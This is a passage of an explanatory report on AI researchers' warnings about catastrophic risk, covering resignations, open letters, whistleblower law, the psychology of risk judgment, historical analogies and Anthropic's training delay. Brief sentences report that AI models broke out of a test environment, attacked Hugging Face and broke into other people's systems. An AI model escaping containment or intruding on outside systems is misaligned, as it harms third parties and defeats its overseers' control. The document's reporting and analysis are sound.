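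Coxon and Hubinger did not fully agree. Coxon had written that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade, a few years away, whereas Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. Someone could accept Hubinger's estimate and still think a catastrophe before 2030 very unlikely.

Hubinger and Marks show that people can speak very bluntly and keep their jobs, at least at first. People may have taken them more seriously than Coxon because nobody could dismiss them as bitter former employees. But both lead teams, and their views on the danger were close to those of their own chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had given similar warnings for years. A junior engineer who called a particular launch reckless would be taking a different risk, and we can infer little about its size from these two cases.

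### What followed

The posts had more than 100 million views within a day, and Fortune (2026) soon put the figure above 150 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and roughly one million for Mrinank Sharma's in February. (A view means only that a post appeared on a screen.) Leike was much more senior and had said something similar, so the quality of the argument probably explains little of the difference.

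Timing is a better explanation. In February and March, polls had shown for the first time that most Americans opposed data centres, and over the summer OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Lichtenberg also points to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, adds that Coxon had arranged for *The Wall Street Journal* to have the story first. Lambert suspects Coxon also asked AI safety groups to spread it, but thinks nobody involved expected it to spread so far.

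Politicians reacted within two days. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Democratic senator Chris Murphy accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", and that the Republican Ted Cruz, who had strongly favoured racing China, said guardrails were needed. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) added that Cruz was now sponsoring a safety-testing bill with senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune. This claim needs confirmation. Lichtenberg, writing two days earlier, quotes strong words from Cruz but mentions no bill.

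Coxon should not get too much credit for legislation. House members had introduced two relevant bills by the time he resigned, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. The FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend work on models that pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in early December that none of the major bills on frontier AI, including a revised FRONTIER Act, had become law.

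In October, David Robinson left OpenAI, and the New York City Council held a hearing on AI while considering ten bills of its own. Coxon testified voluntarily, while Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, appeared under subpoena. *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coxon was now more specific, saying that AI writes most of the code at the labs and that staff no longer check it very carefully. These claims are much more useful to a legislator than a probability of extinction, because an inspector could verify them.

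Turner said he tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon from inside the company by sending Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. By his account, Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals. If he is right, he did everything an employer could ask of a dissenter. He objected privately to the head of the lab and offered a detailed alternative, but it made no visible difference.

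### Marketing, status or a real warning?

Many people doubted that the warnings were sincere. A common charge is that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to attract rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in September, so they did have a financial motive to raise their valuations.

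The charge is weak in Coxon's case. He had left before he owned any Anthropic shares, and he told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's value. He still owned part of OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI too. Hubinger's post is also hard to read as advertising, since it told customers and investors that the company had no plan for controlling what it hoped to build. Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but a company can still benefit from a sincere warning, because an investor might hear only that the technology is immensely powerful.

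Another sceptical view is that people at the labs believe what they say because of the influence of their colleagues. Lambert considers Coxon sincere but writes that staff at the frontier labs, especially Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" and have lost touch with how others see the technology. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport suspects that an ideology of salvation through technology drives them. He thinks the real danger comes from AI agents that run for days without supervision and with tools for hacking, and that the companies could stop building this narrow kind of system without giving up much. A person can also gain status by being alarmed if their group sees alarm as a sign of seriousness.

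But people outside the labs also hold this belief. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The figure was 10% when the question specified a loss of control. Most respondents had no shares in a frontier lab to promote. Their answers are still opinions, and the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, quoted by Willison (2026), complains that people rely on "hand-wavy extrapolation" when asked how the catastrophe would happen.

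Axios replies that it would be reckless to ignore lab staff, because they see models weeks or months before the public does, but admits that such vague warnings are "impossible to validate". The main difficulty with Coxon's posts is that they gave readers almost nothing to check, so readers had to decide whether to trust him.

### Two open letters

Speaking as a group spreads the risk. On 4 June 2024, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

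They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the dangers of AI are perfectly legal. They asked companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of earned pay or shares for making it
- an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- a culture in which staff can discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
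- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

The last request went furthest, because it would let an employee decide that the company's procedures had failed. The companies made no joint promise to adopt the four principles. OpenAI had already begun releasing former staff from its non-disparagement terms after bad publicity the month before. The letter's lasting influence was probably on legislators, who later took up its argument about legal but dangerous work.

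*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter on pacing AI development, came out on July 28, 2026. It had 1,324 names by early August, according to Willison, and eventually nearly 1,400. The signers included Amodei, his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research, arguing that intense competition discourages any company or country from slowing on its own. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

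In Hirschman's terms, the employees used voice when they complained to the government about a race, but this was hardly dissent, because their employers agreed with them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within about a day. The people who could have suppressed the statement supported it, whereas Szilard's 1945 petition never reached the president.

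John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, wrote that he had signed the letter because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Private agreement could not do that. Suppose 300 people at a lab would each sign a critical letter if they knew that 100 others would. If none of them can tell what the others think, nobody signs, and management sees no evidence of concern. A long public list of names solves that problem and makes the next letter easier to organise.

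The letter's practical results are harder to find. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to it. But *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) describes a pause in some evaluations after the companies' models had broken into other people's systems, and those incidents alone could explain that pause. On 28 August, a month after its chief scientist signed the letter, OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than any it had released. This did not contradict the letter, which asked for a way to slow development, not for an actual slowdown. The government was unreceptive at first. In early September the Trump administration was still resisting limits on AI development, and the president was stressing the need to beat China.

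### What keeps people quiet

Money is the most obvious reason researchers stay quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI's exit papers required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After the story appeared, Sam Altman apologised, the company said it would not take anyone's vested shares, and Kokotajlo kept his. Even without such a clause, employees who own shares may hesitate to say something that would lower the value of their own and their colleagues' holdings.

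Confidentiality agreements have a better justification, because labs have real secrets, including some that would help people misuse their models. But the agreements also tend to keep researchers from giving the details that would let others check a warning. Sharma could describe the pressures at Anthropic only in general terms, and people who hear a warning without specifics may decide it has no basis.

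Even researchers who don't care about money can stay silent for fear of helping a worse rival. Coxon had spent most of his three years at OpenAI, and he thought its staff took the danger less seriously than Anthropic's did. Yet the headlines were mostly about Anthropic, because he had just left it. Someone like Mara might reasonably conclude that criticising the more careful lab would only send customers and recruits to the less careful one. But if everyone at the more careful lab reasons this way, the lab loses the criticism that was keeping it careful.

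Employees also watch what happens to others who speak up, though the reasons for it may be unclear. In February 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy. She had opposed erotic content in ChatGPT and doubted that the company could keep it away from teenagers. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and denied any link with her objections. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". Outsiders cannot tell who is right. An employer must be able to act on a genuine complaint against someone who has also criticised its policies, but a colleague who suspects retaliation may become more cautious even if the suspicion is wrong.

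Climate scientists have no comparable employer to fear, but many still do not act. *Climate change engagement of scientists* (Dablander et al., 2024) reports a survey of 9,220 scientists from all disciplines in 115 countries. The great majority were worried about climate change, but only 29% had taken part in advocacy, 23% in legal protest and 10% in civil disobedience. More worried scientists were more likely to be active, though activism may also have increased their worry. These figures are probably too high for scientists in general, because those who care about climate change had more reason to respond.

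Dablander and colleagues explain the gap in two steps. Scientists first have to become willing, and some never do because they doubt that protest works, do not see themselves as activists or fear for their credibility. Those who are willing then need time, skills and a group to join. *Pacing the Frontier* removed most of these obstacles. Signing took a minute, did not require people to see themselves as activists and placed them alongside their own bosses. That may explain why it attracted a hundred times as many signers as *A Right to Warn*, so the difference may overstate any growth in courage.

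### Legal protection in December 2026

The most relevant American law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

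The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might protect the colleague who ran Mara's failed tests but not Mara, who trains models. It also does not cover posts on social media. Coxon probably would not have been protected, because he was a pretraining researcher, spoke publicly, and said he had seen no compromise of safety.

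Mara's best legal argument would concern what her lab published. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, but lets them change a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the rewritten promise may have been lawful. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the release notes that left out the failed tests could matter more than the broken promise. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities or to a superior. Mara could try to rely on it, though she would be reporting a document she had helped to write.

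Federal law offers less protection. It covers people who report securities fraud, which could help an employee whose company had misled investors about safety, but not one whose company had honestly disclosed a reckless plan. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people who report dangers to public safety as well as violations of the law, but Congress has not passed it. The EU's whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026.

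Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, said before the October hearing that whistleblowers "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard". She invited current and former employees to come forward on the record or in confidence (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). Such an invitation gives people a way to raise concerns, but a researcher who accepted it would still have to ask a lawyer whether her confidentiality agreement allowed her to speak.

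## Does the belief change judgment and the risks people accept?

Public warnings about AI and decisions to release models are only as reliable as the judgment of the people who make them. No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI researchers who expect a catastrophe judge risks differently from colleagues who don't. Such an experiment would be hard to run because experimenters can't randomly assign that belief. The evidence comes from experiments on other people, from other dangerous fields, and from a few decisions made by worried scientists and companies.

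The belief could affect a researcher in at least four ways, and each would look different inside a lab.

| Prediction | What would support it at an AI lab |
|---|---|
| Fear makes people more cautious | As a researcher's estimate of the danger rises, she asks for more tests and opposes launches she would once have approved |
| Urgency makes people accept shortcuts or drastic acts | People who expect dangerous AI soonest skip more checks or break more rules than people who expect the same danger later |
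| Familiarity dulls alarm | The same test failure worries staff less the fifth time, though they have learned nothing that makes it safer |
| Commitment makes a project's risks look smaller | Staff rate a test result as less worrying when they think it came from their own model than when they think it came from a rival's |

More than one of these can be true of the same person. Mara might be terrified of AI in general but regard the two failed tests as minor because she has worked on that model for a year.

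### Fear and anger

Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that fearful people estimated risks pessimistically and chose cautiously, while angry people estimated risks optimistically and made riskier choices. In one task, people chose between a programme that would certainly save some victims of a disease and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Lerner and Keltner argue that frightened people feel uncertain and powerless, whereas angry people feel sure of what happened and able to do something about it, and that both groups carry these impressions into unrelated judgments.

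*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* tested the idea on a real threat, with a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans after the September 11 attacks. Fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, and anger did the opposite. This was true both of emotions the researchers induced and of emotions people already felt, which is good evidence that the emotions caused the difference.

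If the same holds at AI labs, Mara's fear of the technology would raise her estimate of the danger, while her anger at her leaders would lower it. A replication gives reason to doubt the effect of anger. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of the four original studies with 780 Americans and found mixed support for the original results. After adjusting for the other emotions, angrier people were more optimistic overall, but they were more pessimistic about bad events such as having a heart attack, and an AI catastrophe would also be a bad event. Angrier people also tended to be more fearful, and without the adjustment they were slightly less optimistic (a correlation of −0.15).

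Fearful people in the replication expected worse outcomes, but they were no more likely to choose the safe programme. The effects were small. The correlations that Lu and colleagues report imply that one standard deviation more fear went with about 0.2 standard deviations less optimism, with anger and happiness held constant. They measured how fearful people generally were and did not try to frighten anyone, so the replication provides little evidence about the effects of sudden alarm.

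A meta-analysis of 68 samples (9,544 participants) found an average correlation of 0.22 between fear and caution, though the results varied a lot. At that correlation, someone in the more fearful half of a group would be in the more cautious half about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if fear and caution were unrelated.

Even if the effect were reliable, we could not use it to predict what a frightened researcher would do, because that depends on which option she considers cautious. Mara could fear the model and insist on more tests, or fear her manager and keep quiet. If she is most afraid of a reckless rival, launching quickly may feel like the safe choice.

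### Stress and hurry

In a typical experiment on stress, volunteers give a speech or do mental arithmetic in front of a stern panel and then choose between gambles. In *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion*, 55 of 75 healthy young people went through such a procedure, and the stressed group took more risks when they could win money. In *The Effects of Social Context and Acute Stress on Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, stressed people gambled more money but entrusted less to a partner. It would be bad if the leaders of two competing labs reacted the same way.

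Other studies have had mixed results. In one experiment, people made safer choices 5 and 18 minutes after the stress began and riskier ones after 28 minutes. A meta-analysis of 11 studies found no reliable effect of stress on whether people prefer a small sum of money now to a larger one later.

These tasks have little in common with a decision at an AI lab. A volunteer knows the odds, risks a small amount of money, decides alone within seconds and recovers from the stress by the evening. An AI researcher may have been under strain for a year and argues with colleagues for weeks over a decision, while most of the people who would suffer from a mistake have no say. Nearly all the important gambles in AI also have unknown odds, and the lottery experiment found no effect on people's dislike of such gambles, known as ambiguity aversion.

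John Darley and Daniel Batson published a better experiment on urgency in 1973. They sent 40 theology students to give a talk in another building, and on the way each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students who had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who had been told they were late. The groups were small, and the late students may have felt a duty to the people waiting for them. But someone who thinks there are three years left to make AI safe has a much stronger reason to hurry than a late speaker does.

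The belief can also seem to justify drastic acts. If an action lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a thousand, it would save about eight million lives on average, and most rules look unimportant beside that. A researcher could use this arithmetic to defend sabotaging a training run, and her chief executive could use it to defend skipping a test to beat a reckless competitor. In both cases, nobody can measure how much the action would lower the risk, and the person who wants to act chooses the figure.

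There is little public evidence that worried AI researchers behave this way. The dissenters who became well known resigned, signed letters, wrote long memos or testified. But an employee who secretly sabotaged a model would not announce it, and an engineer who skipped a check because time was short might not remember doing so.

### What severe burnout does to thinking

The hospital studies could not show whether burnt-out doctors make more mistakes, but psychologists have measured burnt-out people's attention and memory directly. *Cognitive function in clinical burnout* (Gavelin et al., 2022) pooled 17 studies comparing 730 patients with 649 healthy people. Clinical burnout means burnout severe enough to disrupt daily life and require professional treatment. The table gives the gap between the two groups in standard deviations and, assuming scores follow a bell curve, where the average patient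 would rank among 100 healthy people.

| Ability | Gap | Average patient's rank, from the bottom |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verbal or other fluency | −0.53 | 30th |
| Demanding working-memory tasks | −0.47 | 32nd |
| Attention and processing speed | −0.43 | 33rd |
| Executive function, such as switching between tasks | −0.39 | 35th |
| Memory for events | −0.36 | 36th |
| Stored knowledge | −0.10 (could be chance) | 46th |
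| Visual and spatial ability | −0.03 (could be chance) | 49th |

A safety researcher with clinical burnout might therefore know as much as before but find it harder to keep several possible explanations in mind or to stop pursuing a bad one. The largest memory gaps were in remembering to do something later, such as rerunning a test after a bug fix, though the difference between types of memory could be due to chance. Colleagues might not notice, because she could still answer questions about her subject.

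These are moderate effects in quite ill people, and they varied between studies. They shouldn't be applied to everyone who reported some burnout in Greenberg's survey, because Gavelin and colleagues excluded studies of people who had symptoms but no diagnosis or need for treatment. All the studies came from Sweden, the Netherlands and Denmark, and they compared patients with healthy people at a single point in time. Koutsimani and Montgomery point out in *Cognitive Functioning in non-clinical Burnout* that people with poorer cognitive skills may be more prone to burnout.

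The tests are also weak evidence about judgment. Working out whether an unfamiliar AI system is dangerous depends heavily on fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems, which only two of the 17 studies tested. One found that patients did worse, and the other found no difference. According to Rodriguez, Greenberg argued on the podcast that presented his survey that staying in a state of alarm for months harms judgment. He may well be right, but his survey did not measure this effect.

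### Getting used to danger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on a cold morning in January 1986 after rubber seals in one of its booster rockets failed. All seven people on board died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch it. Engineers had designed the rocket's joints so that hot gas would not damage the seals. When they found damage after the second shuttle flight in 1981, they investigated and decided there was still a margin of safety, and the flights continued. More damage followed, and each time they accepted a little more of it as normal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that NASA had mostly followed its own rules, and that each decision had looked reasonable to the people making it.

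The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, and managers overruled them. Feynman, the former Los Alamos theorist, served on the commission that investigated the accident. He reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

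The shuttle's 24 flights without a disaster before Challenger's last launch were weak evidence that the risk was low, though they may have reassured the managers. If the engineers were right that the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99^24, or about 79%. The clean record was therefore almost as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'.

An AI lab could make the same mistake. If Mara's lab released a model in March that had failed two tests and nothing terrible happened, two failures could seem acceptable in the autumn and three the following spring. Staff may also worry less for a good reason, such as finding that one test gives false alarms. To tell these cases apart, someone has to ask what the lab has learned since the last failure, other than that no disaster followed.

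Commitment can have a similar effect without any time passing. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked business students to divide research money between parts of a company. Students who were told that their own earlier choice had gone badly gave that choice more new money than students who had inherited the same bad choice from someone else. Melissa Finucane and colleagues found in 2000 that telling people about a technology's large benefits made them rate its risks as lower, even though they were told nothing about the risks. This effect differs from moral disengagement because the person sees less danger and has no guilt to relieve.

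AI labs are an awkward case for this theory, since many of their leaders expect enormous benefits and still describe the danger as severe. If Marks is right that senior employees are the most concerned, commitment has not made them think AI is safe in general. It could still affect how they judge their own company's next model. A lab could easily test this by asking staff to rate anonymous test results, labelling half as a competitor's, and comparing the ratings.

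### Worried scientists who understate

In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues reviewed comparisons between past climate projections and what later happened. They concluded that scientists had been more likely to underestimate important changes than to overestimate them, although people often assume that frightened scientists exaggerate. For example, the IPCC's 2001 report had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year after 1990, but satellites measured about 3.3 millimetres.

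Brysse and her colleagues blame the values of science. Scientists admire restraint and scepticism, so a dramatic result has to meet a higher standard of proof than a dull one. One exception is the IPCC's 2007 claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, which was a gross overstatement.

Since most IPCC authors who answered *Nature*'s survey thought global warming was a crisis, these findings are good evidence that worry doesn't always lead to exaggeration. They are weaker evidence about individuals, because nobody checked whether the most worried authors made the lowest projections. An IPCC report also has hundreds of authors, and governments approve its summary line by line, which tends to remove startling claims. A researcher who posts an estimate on X faces no such review, and her colleagues may respect her more for a high one.

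Understating a risk is not always safer than overstating it. If scientists understate sea-level rise at 2 millimetres a year, a city that relies on their estimate will build its sea wall too low.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942, three years before the Manhattan Project had a bomb, Oppenheimer gathered a group of theorists at Berkeley, and Teller asked whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which could ignite the air nearby, and the fire might spread around the world. The group had a similar worry about hydrogen in the oceans. Bethe soon concluded that it could not happen, but Oppenheimer took the problem seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell Arthur Compton, who was then in charge of the work.

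The fullest surviving calculation is a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. It compares the rate at which fusing nitrogen adds energy to hot air with the rate at which the air loses energy as radiation, mainly when fast electrons pass close to nuclei. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Even assuming that nitrogen nuclei fused about as easily as physics could allow, they found that the loss was at least 1.6 times the gain at the most dangerous temperature. No bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. They still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

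Writers on catastrophic risk often say that Compton had decided to stop the project if the risk was above about three in a million. The figure comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who published an interview with him in 1959. By her account, the calculated risk was slightly lower, and the work went on.

This is weak evidence that anyone used such a threshold in 1942. Buck was reporting a conversation about events 17 years earlier, and the 1946 report gives only the ratio between energy lost and energy gained, not a probability. Compton gave no number in his memoir, published three years before the interview. He wrote that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending humanity, and that the bomb must never be built unless the theorists firmly concluded that it was safe. Bethe insisted in 1976 that ignition had been simply impossible, not a matter of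 odds. Compton may have given Buck a figure to convey how small the risk was, and she may have taken it for a rule.

The number is still useful for thinking about what risk is acceptable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all equals about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Mara's one in ten is about 33,000 times Compton's supposed limit.

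A calculated risk that small also depends on the calculation being right. Suppose the physicists calculated a three-in-a-million chance of ignition, but there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that they had made a serious mistake and the real chance was 1%. The possible mistake would add ten in a million to the risk, more than three times what they had calculated. Such a mistake was a realistic concern. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

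Only a few scientists and officials knew of the question, and because of the secrecy nobody asked the people who would have died, including the citizens of neutral countries. An elected government had authorised the project during a war, but no government had the right to accept this risk for the whole world. Few people outside the project could have checked the physics, but those who did check it worked for the project, whose fate depended on the answer. The theorists' argument was sound, but it would have been more trustworthy if physicists with no stake in the bomb had looked for flaws in it.

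### A race between two worried labs

A company can take risks that none of its leaders would accept if it had no competitors. Suppose Lab A is the only company that can build a very powerful AI system. It believes the chance of catastrophe is 10% if it hurries and 4% if it spends another six months on safety, so it waits.

Now suppose Lab B can build the same system. Lab A thinks B is less careful, with a 20% chance of catastrophe if B hurries and 8% if B waits. Whichever lab finishes first determines the risk for everyone. If only one lab hurries, it finishes first. Otherwise, each has an even chance. These are the risks to the world as Lab A sees them.

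| | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---:|---:|
| A waits | 6% | 20% |
| A hurries | 10% | 15% |

If A expects B to wait, it should wait too. If A expects B to hurry, it should also hurry, because a 15% risk is better than a 20% risk. With these numbers, A should hurry if it thinks B is more than about 44% likely to hurry. If B reasons the same way, both may hurry even if neither is greedy or careless, leaving the world with a 15% risk when both would have preferred 6%.

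The argument depends on each lab believing that it is the more careful one, and they cannot both be right. If A and B were equally careful and a hurried system from either carried a 15% risk, A could not reduce that risk by hurrying when B hurried. A lab that overestimates its own safety will therefore see a moral reason to race where none exists, which makes bias towards one's own project especially dangerous here. If the labs also want the money and prestige of being first badly enough, each will hurry even when it expects the other to wait.

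In a comment on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley applied this reasoning to Anthropic and called stopping alone "a bad bet" if a rival would be much less careful. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company as saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider discussion that is missing.

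### Anthropic's six-week delay

In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recent progress had convinced him that AI companies must slow down, and he acknowledged that commercial incentives can create "a race to the bottom". On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to other projects, including alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

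Growing worry seems to have led to caution here. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it.

The delay seems to have done much less to postpone the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. One reason the effect is so small is that Anthropic postponed a single training run and continued its other research.

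The group was more impressed by another of Amodei's measures, a trial in which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with AI research | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
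| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei suggests as a law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

The second and third rows assume that the waiting periods stay in force throughout the period of fastest progress, so they aren't directly comparable with a single delay. Lifland also stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain. But the contrast shows that the size of a company's sacrifice is a poor measure of how much it improves safety. A six-week delay could lose Anthropic a large part of its lead and give everyone else only a few extra days. The delay may be worth more if the company uses it to make the next model much harder to steal or better behaved, which the estimate doesn't include.

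Some people doubted that the pause was a sacrifice. Another LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had complained to Fortune about earlier slowdowns at the labs in September, saying that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" by every company, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

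*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had argued that month that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest could not be aligned, and that he was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. The sale went ahead on 19 November and raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei could reply that the money helps Anthropic stay ahead of less careful companies, but the same argument keeps both labs running in the example.

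In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments, which could make it very small. The 1942 question of whether an atomic bomb would ignite the nitrogen in the air was different, because the answer did not depend on anyone's choices. But someone still has to judge how large the risk is when a particular AI model is ready. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. He also wants governments to have the legal power to block dangerous training and releases. Without that power, the judgment is left to people who have spent years on the project and own shares in the company.

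## What helps, and can treating the distress silence a valid warning?

Clinicians have developed several therapies for moral injury but have tested them almost entirely on soldiers and veterans. Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial of any treatment for distressed AI researchers. Advice for someone like Mara therefore has to come from research on veterans and hospital staff, and from a few people who offer therapy and coaching in AI safety.

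### Two therapies for veterans

*A Controlled Trial of Adaptive Disclosure–Enhanced to Improve Functioning* (Litz, Yeterian and colleagues, 2024) studied 174 American veterans who had PTSD related to a moral injury or the loss of a comrade. The researchers randomly assigned 89 of them to an enhanced form of a therapy called adaptive disclosure, and 85 to present-centred therapy, which offers support and practical help with current problems but excludes discussion of the trauma. Both therapies lasted 12 sessions.

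In adaptive disclosure, the patient chooses a "compassionate moral authority", such as a trusted relative. The patient writes an account of what happened, a description of the harm it has done since, and finally a reply in that person's voice, and reads all three aloud to the therapist. In the reply, the moral authority often expresses alarm and disappointment, but also urges the patient to make amends and recalls the good they have done. Between sessions, the patient practises a meditation on goodwill towards oneself and others, and does small tasks meant to repair relationships and daily life. Litz and colleagues call this a "yes–and" approach, because the therapist accepts the patient's sense of responsibility and then asks what the patient can do about it. They contrast it with therapies that try to persuade patients they are less to blame than they think.

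After treatment, 57% of the adaptive disclosure group had probably recovered their ability to function at work, with friends and at home, compared with 36% of the present-centred therapy group. For PTSD, the figures were 15% and 3%. The average advantage of adaptive disclosure was small for functioning (0.15 standard deviations) and larger for PTSD (0.39), but neither lasted to the follow-ups at three and six months. Only 84 of the 174 veterans completed the six-month assessment, so the later results are uncertain. The same therapists delivered both treatments, and they found it frustrating to avoid talking about the trauma in present-centred therapy, which may have made them less effective at it. The main outcomes did not include moral injury.

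Health.mil's *Adaptive Disclosure for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2026), a US military evidence brief, took this trial into account and still found too little evidence to recommend for or against the therapy.

Results for the Impact of Killing treatment are somewhat better. Maguen, Gloria and colleagues (2026), in *Psychotherapy for Impact of Killing During War*, randomly assigned 100 veterans, 98 of them men, to this treatment or to present-centred therapy. Some had killed, while others, such as medics who could not save someone, felt responsible for a death. On the same 30-point disability scale that Litz and colleagues used, the Impact of Killing group improved by 3.5 points more than the other group, or about half a standard deviation. The confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 5.65 points, so the true advantage could be very small. The group also improved more on PTSD and moral injury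 symptoms, but not on a broader measure of quality of life. Angelo (2026), in *Treating Moral Injury*, reports that the improvement in PTSD lasted six months.

The participants in both trials differed greatly from a researcher with a desk job. *Moral injury prevention and intervention* (Williamson, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 treatment studies, 12 of which involved veterans or serving military personnel. The other tested a six-hour workbook on 102 university students who had wronged someone. The workbook increased their self-forgiveness, especially when they thought the wrong was serious.

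### A past act and a continuing job

*Treatment for Moral Injury* (Burkman, Gloria and colleagues, 2022) describes the ten sessions of Impact of Killing in detail. The last column of the table shows how each stage might work for Mara.

| Sessions | What the veteran does | How it might fit Mara |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Rates beliefs such as "I deserve to suffer for killing" and learns how other veterans reacted | Hearing that colleagues feel the same could help, though nobody has collected their reactions in this way |
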